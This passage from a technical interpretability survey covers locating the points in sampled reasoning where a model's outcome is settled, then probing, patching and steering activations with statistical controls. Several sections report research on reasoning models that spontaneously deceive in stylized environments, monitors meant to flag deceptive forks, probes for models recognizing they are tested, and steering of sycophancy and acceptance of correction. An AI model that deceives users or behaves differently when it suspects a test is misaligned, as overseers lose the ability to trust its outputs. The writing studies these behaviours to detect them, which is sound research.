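Merrill and Srivastava checked the forks with paid annotators. They used 100 examples in each of two tasks, with five people per example. In one task, the annotators read an excerpt from a deceptive sample and predicted what the model would do. When the excerpt stopped just before the fork, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When the excerpt included the fork, the majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases.

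In the other task, they marked the first sentence where the decision became clear. In about a third of individual responses, they answered that no decision was clear yet. When the majority chose a sentence, it was the fork in 96.8% of cases.

These results support the resampling estimates, but they also suggest that many forks are just where the model writes down its choice. In one maze example, the fork was a sentence concluding that "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable". Activations at the end of such a sentence will predict deception because the move is already in the text (token commitment). Evidence that the model decided before writing its choice has to come from forks whose wording does not yet reveal that choice, such as the opening sentences about identity theft.

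### Detecting forks from text, activations and attention

A monitor would need to recognize a fork without generating 50 continuations. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to do this in four environments and tested them on the fifth. The input included the sentence being judged, so the classifiers had to recognize a fork that had just happened, not predict one. They compared classifiers using word frequencies, activations at the sentence's last token, and attention statistics, such as how strongly that token attends to the current sentence compared with earlier ones.

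| Input | AUROC for forks toward deception, across four models |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies, current sentence | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Activations | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Attention statistics | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.70 to 0.76 |

Forks toward honesty gave similar results. Training on only one environment lowered the AUROC for forks toward deception to 0.58–0.64 for activations and 0.62–0.69 for attention.

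The internal signals therefore transfer between environments better than word counts do, though not well enough for a reliable alarm. Word counts transfer badly because the vocabulary changes, from "commission" in one environment to "lying" in another. The text may still contain the information, since the annotators could often recognize a fork by reading it. A language model that reads the same excerpt would be a fairer baseline than word counts.

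### Changing the activations at a fork

Merrill and Srivastava then tested whether activations at these forks affect what the model writes. For each fork toward deception, they paired the original deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same preceding text. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence and replaced the activations of selected attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between positions, with those from the honest continuation, token by token, a technique called patching.

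They ranked the heads by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, then chose the smallest set that, when patched, at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence on validation examples from the card game. They measured this probability as the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities. The sets contained 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads. The table shows how much patching them reduced the probability on new examples from the game.

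| Model | Heads | Honest activations | Deceptive activations from unrelated samples | Honest activations in random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 45.5% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 57.6% | 32.5% | 10.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 53.2% | 34.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 75.4% | 67.1% | 27.9% |

The same heads worked in the other environments, where honest activations reduced the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%, depending on the model.

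The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, but the evidence that they carry something specific to honesty is weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, activations from unrelated deceptive samples had nearly the same effect as activations from honest samples, so most of the reduction there seems to come from replacing the original content with anything else. The measure adds to this problem because it tracks the probability of one exact sentence, and a patch can make that sentence improbable while leaving the model just as likely to deceive in other words. A better control would patch in activations from a different deceptive continuation of the same text, which would change the wording but not the outcome.

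Another control added a direction pointing from honest toward deceptive activations, which should not make a deceptive sentence less likely. It reduced the probability by no more than 11% in the three R1-Distill models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the probability by 21.1% in the card game and 50.6% elsewhere, another sign that almost any disturbance of these heads affects this model.

The steering experiment measured behavior directly, though only in R1-Distill Qwen-7B. For each environment, the researchers chose ten cuts that came just before a fork and from which the model often went on to deceive. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads, but only for the first 50 generated tokens. The deception rate fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They describe a comparison with a shuffled direction but give no number for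 it in the text. If the 63.0% comes from the continuations used to select the cuts, some of the drop would occur without steering, because cuts chosen for their high estimated deception rates tend to show lower rates when sampled again.

Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record actions, not intentions. Every maze move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. They also point out that the environments are stylized, that the 0.3 threshold is a choice, and that patching tested the probability of a sentence, not the model's final action.

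### Why an uncertain token need not be a fork

Looking for forks where the model is unsure of the next token would take much less compute. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token is certain. A fork needs some uncertainty. If the most likely token has probability q of at least 0.5, the expected squared change in the outcome's probability at that position cannot exceed q(1 − q), which is about 0.01 for q = 0.99.

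But high entropy doesn't by itself indicate a fork. A model may be equally likely to write "Here is" or "Here's" without any effect on whether it refuses. A fork depends on how much pₜ differs between the possible tokens, which entropy doesn't measure. A particular sample can also fork where entropy is low, since the model will occasionally draw a token with a probability of 1%, and that token may change the outcome.

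*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares several ways of choosing where to cut a solution. It aims to improve reinforcement learning, where branching at a useful point helps show which step deserves credit. Four models worked on competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut each solution at up to 128 line breaks and sampled 16 continuations from each cut to estimate the probability of a correct answer. Each method then picked ten cuts and was scored on how closely straight lines between those points matched the full curve of estimated probabilities.

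Entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks blindly. The methods that did best look for changes in the answer the model would give if it had to stop. One inserts "So the final answer is" at each cut and compares the next-token probabilities at neighboring cuts. The other two use the activations. One of the three ranked first in all eight combinations of model and question set, although the margins were sometimes small. On the science questions, the two methods that need no fitting had average errors of 5.94 and 5.99, compared with 6.04 when GPT-5.5 read the solution and rated the importance of each step.

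In one mathematics solution, the ten cuts chosen with the inserted question covered changes in probability totaling 1.56. The ten chosen by entropy covered changes totaling 0.44, and six of those cuts were in a stretch where every continuation was already correct. Some of the apparent changes are probably noise, because each cut had only 16 continuations.

The answer a model gives when interrupted is not the same as pₜ. In the digit-counting task, for example, a model interrupted halfway through will give a guess that may change with every digit. If the model counts reliably, though, the probability that its final answer will be "even" stays close to 0 or 1 throughout. Using changes in the interrupted answer to choose candidates therefore takes little compute, but resampling is still needed to tell whether they are forks.

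### Making the estimates cheaper

Resampling at every token wastes computation if pₜ hardly changes between forks. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) take advantage of this in *Forking Fast*. They collected 1.77 billion tokens of continuations from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With 20 continuations per alternative token, the curves jumped everywhere. With 1,000, they were smooth except for a few sharp changes, so most of the apparent forks in the smaller dataset were noise. The difference between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, as expected for random draws.

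Their method first searches for points where the answers change abruptly, then averages neighboring estimates between those points. With five continuations at every token, averaging was as accurate as using about 22 times as many continuations without it. That factor fell to about 7 with 30 continuations and 1.6 with 100. Resampling only every few tokens saves more computation, and the two methods together cut computation to an eighth with a small increase in error.

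Smoothing saves the least at the largest forks, where precision matters most, and its estimates there were slightly worse than the raw ones. Wide spacing between cuts also misses forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.07 when the cuts were four tokens apart to 0.16 when they were 16 apart. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time. A sensible use of the method is to find candidate regions with little compute, then use the rest to sample many continuations at every token within them.

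### Noise in the curve

With 50 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.07 for a single estimate and at most 0.10 for the difference between two neighboring estimates. The threshold of 0.3 is therefore about three standard errors of the difference.

That test is strict for one sentence but less strict for a long sample. If pₜ stays at 0.5 through 60 sentences, the largest apparent rise will typically be about 0.23, and about 5% of such samples will have at least one rise above 0.3. Merrill and Srivastava compare fewer neighboring cuts than that, but their search follows the largest rises. Noise can't explain a fork rate of 58.2%, but it may explain much of the lowest rates, such as the 2.0% for deceptive samples by R1-Distill Qwen-14B in the job-offer environment.

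Selection also inflates the estimated size of real forks. If the true rise is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.10, the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.3 about 31% of the time. The estimates that pass average 0.36, because only those with an upward error of more than 0.05 can pass. Drawing a new set of continuations on both sides of the candidate fork, and reporting the difference from that set alone, corrects this.

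Merrill and Srivastava used 100 deceptive samples from the card game to test whether 50 continuations are enough. Estimates from 50 continuations differed from those from 100 by an average of 0.033, and they located 94.4% of the rises of at least 0.3 to within one sentence. With ten continuations, the figures were 0.103 and 74.0%. But the smaller sets were drawn from the same 100 continuations, so their estimates share some of the errors. Measured against the true probability, the average error of a 50-continuation estimate is about 1.4 times as large, or 0.047.

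The variance shares are even more sensitive to noise, because squaring turns every error into a positive contribution. With 50 continuations and probabilities near 0.5, each squared change is too large by about 0.01 on average. Over 60 sentences this adds 0.6, although the true total can't exceed 0.25. To avoid this, divide the continuations at each cut into two independent halves, A and B, and replace the squared change with

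(p̂ₜᴬ − p̂ₜ₋₁ᴬ)(p̂ₜᴮ − p̂ₜ₋₁ᴮ)

The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so this product is correct on average. A single product can be negative, but the products should add up to p₀(1 − p₀) when averaged over many randomly drawn samples. If they don't, the continuations may have been generated with different settings, or the samples may have been selected by outcome.

### Training probes on labels from resampling

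Noisy labels also limit what a probe can learn. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a wrong solution to a math problem became unrecoverable. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampled 4 to 16 continuations at about every second step to estimate the chance of a correct answer. They defined the failing step as the first one where this estimate and all later ones were 0.1 or lower.

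No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution. For the smaller model, a probe trained directly on the failing step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. The rule does well because the failing step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

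The labels were unstable. Two sets of continuations covered 815 of the same solutions, all of which were labeled as having a failing step based on the smaller set. Based on the larger set, 84 of them were labeled differently, usually as problems that had been out of reach from the start. Such disagreement is expected with so few continuations. With eight, a point is labeled unrecoverable only if all eight fail, which happens 17% of the time even when each has a 20% chance of success.

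Subhnil and colleagues suspect that label noise is the main reason for the poor results. An average of five probes did beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, which suggests that the activations contain some information beyond length. The team also read some activations from too early a position, which may also have hurt the results. Another possible reason is that the definition of the failing step depends on estimates from later in the solution, so the text up to that step may not determine whether it is the failing one. The outcome probability pₜ does not have this problem, because it depends only on the text already written.

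A rule based only on position would also be a useful baseline for the fork detectors that Merrill and Srivastava trained. The forks tend to come in the second half of the reasoning, and some of the attention statistics, such as how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens, change as the text gets longer. A detector could therefore score above 0.5 partly by measuring how much the model has written.

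## Comparing activations after the samples part, and ruling out the wording

Once two samples of a prompt have different tokens, their activations always differ. The meaning of this difference depends on where the researcher reads the activations and how much of the difference the words alone explain.

### Where to read the activations

Suppose a researcher has found the fork in each of the 30 samples of the borderline request. Four reading positions are common:

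| Position | Text behind the activation | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the fork | Everything up to the fork | Whether the earlier text already favored an outcome |
| At the fork token | The same text plus the fork token | What the model makes of the token that changed the odds |
| Average over the response | The whole response, including the verdict | That refusals and answers differ somewhere |
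| Last token | The whole response | What the model represents once the outcome is known |

If two samples share all their text up to the fork, their activations just before it are identical, so a comparison at that position needs samples whose earlier text differs. Any difference in activations there was already present before the fork token, which makes this the best of the four places to look for a decision made earlier in the text.

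At the fork token, the activations differ partly because the two words, such as "risky" and "common", mean different things. But if a probe trained on forks with other words gives "risky" a higher refusal score than "common", the model probably also represents what the word implies for the outcome.

Averaging activations over the response hides when the groups start to differ. Suppose a refusal has 200 tokens, and its activations differ from those of an answer by 5 units at the 20 tokens that state the verdict and are the same elsewhere. The averages then differ by 0.5 units. If that happens in every sample, a probe on the averages can separate the groups almost perfectly, even though nothing distinguished them before the verdict.

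The last token is often a period or an end marker, so it may be the same in both groups. But its activation can depend on everything the model has written, including the verdict, the tone and the length.

### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, produces an activation difference that contains the chosen answer by construction. The method uses multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where A means yes and B means no. The researchers append A to one copy of the question and B to another, and read the activation at the letter. They subtract the activation for the answer that opposes the behavior from the activation for the answer that matches it, then average these differences over many questions.

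The model makes no choice here, because the researchers supply both letters. All the text before the letter is the same in both copies, so the difference can't contain an earlier decision by the model. Rimsky and colleagues point out that activations in this format always separate by letter, so they looked for a further separation by behavior, which appeared about a third of the way through the layers. If the matching answer is A in half the questions and B in the rest, the effect of the letter cancels out in the average, leaving roughly the difference between having just given one kind of answer and having just given the other.

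Adding or subtracting the vectors can still steer the model's behavior. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of accepting correction by developers was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. Steering had less effect on sycophancy, with corresponding probabilities of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56.

Researchers were still using CAA in 2026. *How Far Can You Steer?* applied it to seven behaviors in four models, again reading activations at the answer's position. On new multiple-choice questions, the selected settings moved the target answer's probability by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Vectors built after randomly reversing half the pairs had almost no effect, so the pairing of answers with behaviors matters.

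The effects carried over unevenly to free text, which a judge model scored from 0 to 4. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77. For hallucination, adding the vector and subtracting it both raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

A vector can also steer the model toward an answer letter instead of a behavior. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of social situations in which an action is taboo, normal or expected. They computed CAA vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors.

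With the original letters, steering raised the log probability of the target option by 4.63 relative to the option it was meant to replace. When the letters were reassigned to different meanings, the old target letter still gained 3.00 to 4.13 over the other old letter, while the option with the intended meaning changed by −0.97 to 2.18. On a dataset of moral judgments, however, the vectors' effect depended more on the meaning than on the letter under every reassignment.

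Gao and colleagues measured the activations just before the answer, after the model had seen the lettered options. Measuring them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, reduced the letter effect by 98.3%. Activations just before an answer therefore contain information about which token the model is about to write. The same problem can affect a same-prompt split. If the next word in most refusals is "can't", a probe one token earlier may detect only that "can't" has become likely. Reading several tokens earlier, or testing on refusals that use other words, reduces this risk.

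### ROAST

Su and colleagues built their vectors from text that the model had generated itself. ROAST, short for Rollout-based On-distribution Activation Steering Technique, uses a same-prompt split to make models more accurate:

1. Take 100 training questions and sample 64 responses to each at temperature 0.8, or 8 responses if the task uses a chat format.
2. Have a verifier compare each response with a reference answer and label it correct or incorrect.
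3. Read the activation at the last token of every response. For each question, subtract the average for incorrect responses from the average for correct ones.
4. Scale each question's difference to length 1, average over questions, and scale the result to length 1.
5. On new questions, add the vector at the first generated token, at a strength chosen on separate questions. The addition goes to the feed-forward block of every layer, the part that processes each position separately.

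With Norm(x) = x/‖x‖ and m questions, the vector is

v = Norm[(1/m) Σᵢ Norm(μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)]

The inner scaling gives every question equal weight, however large its activations are. It also gives full weight to a question whose difference is mostly noise, for example because only one of its 64 responses was correct. Noise from different questions tends to cancel, since the average of 100 independent random directions of length 1 has length about 0.1. The method works best if most questions share a direction.

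ROAST skips questions that the model always gets right. If the model never gets a question right, the published algorithm uses the reference answer as the correct response. For those questions, the algorithm compares the model's writing with someone else's, so the vector can pick up differences in style that have nothing to do with correctness.

The table shows average accuracy with vectors from 100 questions. The six tasks include sentiment classification, general knowledge and common sense. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

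| Model and test | No steering | CAA | ROAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six tasks | 46.0% | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, six tasks | 45.3% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, six tasks | 67.4% | 61.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 48.9% | 48.6% | 58.5% |

These results come from two random seeds, and the GSM8K figure for ROAST has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. On the same problems, the larger Qwen3-8B improved only from 92.6% to 93.0%.

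Su and colleagues also varied parts of the method. On a task that asks whether a sentence from a movie review is positive or negative, Qwen3-0.6B was right 78.8% of the time without steering. Steering gave these results:

| Variation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supplied responses instead of sampled ones | 78.5% |
| 8 samples per question | 82.7% |
| 64 samples per question | 85.2% |
| 128 samples per question | 82.7% |
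| Reading at token 1 | 78.8% |
| Reading at token 32 | 83.1% |
| Reading at token 128 | 84.6% |
| Reading at the last token | 85.2% |

Sampling the model's own responses clearly helped on this task, but on competition math, the differences between sampled and supplied responses were about as large as the variation between seeds. Giving each question equal weight improved the six-task average in only four of six comparisons, and never by more than 0.9 points.

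The results across the token positions where activations were read are consistent with a vector that reflects what the response says. The vector from token 1 was useless, and vectors from later tokens worked better. In an example from the sentiment task, the model writes "positive" first and then several lines of justification, so the last token comes well after the outcome.

Better steering therefore doesn't show that the vector encodes a prior decision. Correct solutions may be better organized than incorrect ones. A vector that makes the model work in an orderly way would then raise accuracy, even if no early state in the original samples had determined whether the answer would be right. In one GSM8K example, the steered response begins by proposing to track the money "step by step". The vector also comes from the last token but is applied at the first, and the same direction may have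 different effects at the two positions. CAA shows that steering doesn't require a prior decision, since its vectors steer the model even though the model made no decision in the data used to compute them.

### Five controls for the wording

Suppose a probe reads the activation 20 tokens into each reply, and its AUROC for refusal within prompts is 0.75. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for five controls. The predictions for sampling noise assume that the random draw that decides whether the model refuses comes after token 20, so the 0.75 arose by chance in these samples.

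| Control | Sampling noise | Token commitment | Upstream decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a text classifier on the same 20 tokens | Probe and classifier both score 0.5 on new samples | Classifier matches the probe | Probe can beat a simple classifier |
| Cut the text before any words that give the outcome away | 0.5 | Falls to about 0.5 | Stays above 0.5 |
| Compare activations only at matching tokens | 0.5 | Falls, and reaches 0.5 if the match covers the committing words | Stays above 0.5 |
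| Shuffle the labels within each prompt | True labels do no better than shuffled ones | True labels do better | True labels do better |
| Test on new prompts and wordings | 0.5 | Falls where refusals use other words | Stays above 0.5 if the signal is general |

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers score such probes on 400 prompts, some written as tests and some taken from real users. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Any direction that tracks the prompt's format will therefore score well on this set, whether or not the model recognizes a test.

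Samples of the same prompt resemble each other more than samples of different prompts do, so word counts will usually separate them less well. But a probe that beats word counts may only be making better use of the text. The activations are computed from the text, so in principle a good enough predictor could do equally well from the text alone. A fairer comparison is a language model trained to predict the outcome from the prompt and the same 20 tokens. The resampled outcome probability pₜ gives the ceiling, because no predictor given only the text or the activations up to token t can do better on average. If the language model comes close to that ceiling, the activations can improve the prediction only a little.

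Deception researchers already use a version of the second control, which cuts the text. Natarajan and colleagues trained instruction-pair probes, which compare a model's activations on a statement after an instruction to be honest with its activations on the same statement after an instruction to deceive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the activations covered "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

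Removing the answer leaves the instruction in place, and the model can use it at every token. That may be why the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to omit damaging facts. It told the truth about a software fault. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

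In a same-prompt split, both groups have the same instructions, so where the researcher cuts the text matters more. Removing only the last five tokens before the answer isn't enough if the model writes "I should decline" a hundred tokens earlier. A person or a judge model can mark the first sentence that reveals the outcome, and the researcher can cut before it. The cut must come at the same token number in both groups. If the researcher cuts refusals after 20 tokens and answers after 200, the length of the text reveals the label.

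Matching tokens removes the direct effect of the current word. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 4 at every period and 1 at every comma, whatever the outcome. If 70% of the readings from refusals fall on periods and 30% on commas, and the reverse holds for answers, the averages are 3.1 and 1.9. The difference of 1.2 comes entirely from punctuation. To avoid it, compute the difference separately for each token w and then combine the results:

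v = Σ a(w) [μ₁(w) − μ₀(w)]

Here μ₁(w) and μ₀(w) are the group averages at token w, and the weights a(w) add up to 1. Earlier words can still differ, so a stricter version matches the last three or four tokens. Researchers can't match samples this way at the fork token, because the difference in tokens there is what they want to study.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In the example with 12 refusals and 18 answers, the researcher randomly reassigns the 12 refusal labels among the 30 samples and repeats the whole analysis, perhaps 1,000 times. If the true labels give a stronger result than 99% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. A difference caused by token commitment would also pass this test, because the words differ between the groups.

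The shuffling has to stay within each prompt. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.9 only because it identifies the prompts with high propensities, shuffling within prompts leaves the AUROC at 0.9, which shows that the probe can't distinguish between samples from the same prompt. Shuffling across prompts lowers it to 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the probe can.

Every shuffle must also repeat any choices the researcher made, such as picking the best layer. Each published score that Noël examined was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. The largest of several dozen noisy values is well above zero even when the direction is meaningless. When Noël randomly reversed the pairs used to build the directions, the resulting directions for four models reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the average for reversed pairs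 under both prompt formats that Noël tried.

New wordings can change the direction itself. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then put all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different wordings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording that suggested ordinary use reversed the correlation between model size and score, from +0.94 to −0.82.

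These directions come from comparing different prompts, which a same-prompt split avoids. But the vector from a same-prompt split still depends on which prompts the researcher wrote. Su and colleagues split responses into correct and incorrect ones for two sentiment tasks, one with two labels and one with five, and the resulting vectors had a cosine of only about 0.09. A sensible check is to compute the vector separately from differently worded groups of prompts and report the cosines between them. Agreement between these groups is much stronger evidence that the vector doesn't depend on wording than agreement between random halves of similar prompts.

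A signal that fails on new wordings may still reflect an upstream decision that the model represents differently in each task. Passing all five controls is not conclusive either, because the probe might detect a subtle cue in the text that the text classifier missed. Such a probe would still be useful for monitoring.

### Why the average curve rises before the outcome

A researcher can run a probe at every token and plot the average score over the samples that ended in refusal. The curve usually rises well before the refusal. Selecting samples by their outcome is enough to produce this rise, so it doesn't by itself show that the model was gradually deciding to refuse.

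Assume a perfect probe that reports the outcome probability pₜ. A beginning with a high pₜ leads to refusal more often, so it is more common among refusals than among all samples. Its share grows by a factor of pₜ/p₀. The average among refusals is therefore

E[pₜ | Y = 1] = E[pₜ · pₜ/p₀] = E[pₜ²]/p₀

Over all samples, pₜ has mean p₀, so E[pₜ²] = p₀² + Var(pₜ). Substituting gives

E[pₜ | Y = 1] = p₀ + Var(pₜ)/p₀

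The same steps for the samples that ended in an answer give

E[pₜ | Y = 0] = p₀ − Var(pₜ)/(1 − p₀)

The curves separate as soon as any token affects the odds of the outcome. The gap between them is Var(pₜ)/(p₀(1 − p₀)), the share of the outcome's variance that the tokens so far account for. This gap can't shrink as the text gets longer.

Suppose a model starts with no plan and writes five sentences. Each sentence independently has a 0.5 probability of sounding cautious, and the model refuses if at least three do.

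| Sentences written | Average pₜ among refusals | Average pₜ among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Among samples that end in a refusal, the average probability of refusing climbs steadily, but few individual samples follow it closely. After three sentences, only 25% of these samples are certain to end in a refusal, and 19% are still more likely to end in an answer.

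A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If every refusal jumps from 0.5 to 1 at a single sentence, but that sentence's position varies between samples, the average rises gradually. Plotting individual samples shows whether the changes are gradual or sudden, if the estimates are precise enough.

To avoid the selection effect, the researcher can group samples by the probe's score instead of by outcome, and check how often each group ends in refusal, counting the samples that end in answers too. If the probe is well calibrated, about 75% of the samples that score 0.75 after three sentences will end in refusal. That score doesn't mean that a refusal was already determined at that point.

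### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long divided trials with the same stimulus by what the animal chose. For *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996), Britten, Newsome and colleagues recorded 299 neurons in MT, a brain area that responds to visual motion, while four monkeys watched moving dots. Some dots moved together in one direction and the rest randomly. After two seconds, the monkey looked toward one of two targets to report the direction. When the motion was weak, the monkeys gave both answers to the same kind of stimulus.

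For each neuron, the researchers compared firing rates between the two choices using choice probability. This is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial in which the monkey chose the opposite direction. It equals the AUROC of a probe that reads only that neuron. Choice probability averaged about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more before choices of their preferred direction.

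Britten and colleagues' analysis resembles a careful same-prompt split. They used a stimulus only if the monkey had made at least three correct and three incorrect choices. Before combining stimuli, they rescaled each stimulus's firing rates by their mean and standard deviation, so that differences between stimuli would not be mistaken for differences between choices. They also shuffled the choices 2,000 times to estimate what chance would produce. About a quarter of the neurons were individually significant.

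The relationship appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of the neural response. Britten and colleagues took it as a sign that the monkey uses these neurons to judge motion, so random variation in their firing influences its choice. But such a correlation can also arise if the choice affects the neuron through feedback, or if a common input affects both, as Macke and Nienborg discuss in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*.

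Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested the causal account in V2, another visual area. They added random variation to the stimulus and measured how strongly it influenced the monkeys' choices at each point in the trial. If neurons relay the stimulus to the decision, their activity should be most closely related to the choice when the stimulus influences the choice most. Instead, the stimulus's influence and the neurons' correlation with the choice changed in opposite directions over the trial, according to *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, a conference abstract about the same work. The abstract concludes that signals from elsewhere in the brain, similar to attention, contribute to the correlation. Some of the activity may therefore result from a choice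 that was already forming.

Brain recordings show a similar rising average. Before a person makes a spontaneous movement, such as flexing a wrist, electrodes on the scalp record a slow build-up called the readiness potential. Many researchers had read it as preparation for the movement. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that the movement begins when a randomly fluctuating signal happens to cross a threshold. Aligning the recordings at the movement and averaging backward would then select stretches in which the signal was rising. Their simulated signals produced a similar ramp. A plot of probe scores aligned to the word "can't" could be misread in the same way, with a rise caused by the alignment taken as preparation for the word.

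The comparison with brains is limited because brains vary before the choice, in ways the experimenter observes only in part. Two trials with the same stimulus can begin in different states, and a neuron's choice probability can exceed 0.5 before the stimulus appears. Samples from an ordinary language model, by contrast, differ only through the tokens drawn.

An earlier choice can affect a later activation only through the text, so any words that could have had an effect are visible in the transcript. This makes the direction of influence easier to establish. If a researcher finds a difference in activations after the model has written "Sorry", the word could be responsible, and the researcher can check by rerunning the model with another word in its place.

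### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can judge afterward if they intended a word in their output. He inserted an unrelated word into a model's side of the conversation, as if the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

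In another condition, Lindsey added a vector representing the inserted word to the model's activations at positions before that word. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so the text alone could not explain the difference in answers. The answers appeared to depend on a comparison between the word and the model's earlier activations, which attention makes available at later positions.

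The question is closer to a test of whether the earlier state had made the word likely. The answer doesn't show that a model can tell an inserted word from one it has sampled, because both leave the same activations. A model that sampled an unrelated word by chance would be just as likely to deny that the word was its own.

Asking a model whether it meant to refuse could therefore recover some information about its state before the refusal. But when the propensity to refuse is 0.4, the same starting state can lead to either a refusal or an answer. The model might truthfully say that it intended whichever one it gave, and its reply would not show whether anything besides random token sampling determined the outcome.

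## Testing the difference by intervening on the model

Probes and group averages can show that activations go together with outcomes, but not that they influence them. To test for influence, a researcher has to change the activations and sample again. Suppose a same-prompt split has produced a vector v that points from answers toward refusals. Different experiments support different claims about it:

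| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The vector can change the behavior | Add v during generation |
| The model normally uses this direction | Remove the part of the activations that lies along v |
| The direction accounts for why these samples diverged | Swap activations between two branches at a fork |

The steering results above for tool calls, spontaneous deception and ROAST all come from adding a vector, so they support only the claim that adding it can change the behavior.

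### Adding a vector

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 requests that conflict mildly with its values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model put off answering 42 of them, for example by asking a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali took half of the requests and computed the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token between those the model put off and the rest, then added this vector at various strengths while the model responded to the other half.

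| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests met with a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Steering with the vector raised the rate of the behavior from 40% with no steering to 86%. The abstract's increase from 0% to 86% instead uses a starting rate measured while steering hard in the opposite direction.

At a strength of 12, the added vector was about as long as the activation itself, which had a median length of 12.1. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also reports steering vectors much larger than the natural changes in a model's activations. Adding a vector that large can cause a response that would never occur in ordinary use. This is the main reason adding a vector is the weakest test. The test shows that later layers react to v, but v may hardly vary without steering.

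The effect of a vector also can't show that it is the right one. For a small push, the change in the next-token scores is roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as well as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derive this result and conclude that behavior alone cannot identify a unique steering direction.

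Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They compared vectors from two extraction methods on five traits, including politeness, and found similar results even when the vectors pointed in different directions. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Partly opposite vectors should not both make a text more positive, so perhaps neither had much effect.

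### Removing a direction

To test whether the model uses a direction, a researcher can delete it from the activations. With v̂ for v scaled to length 1, the replacement is

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

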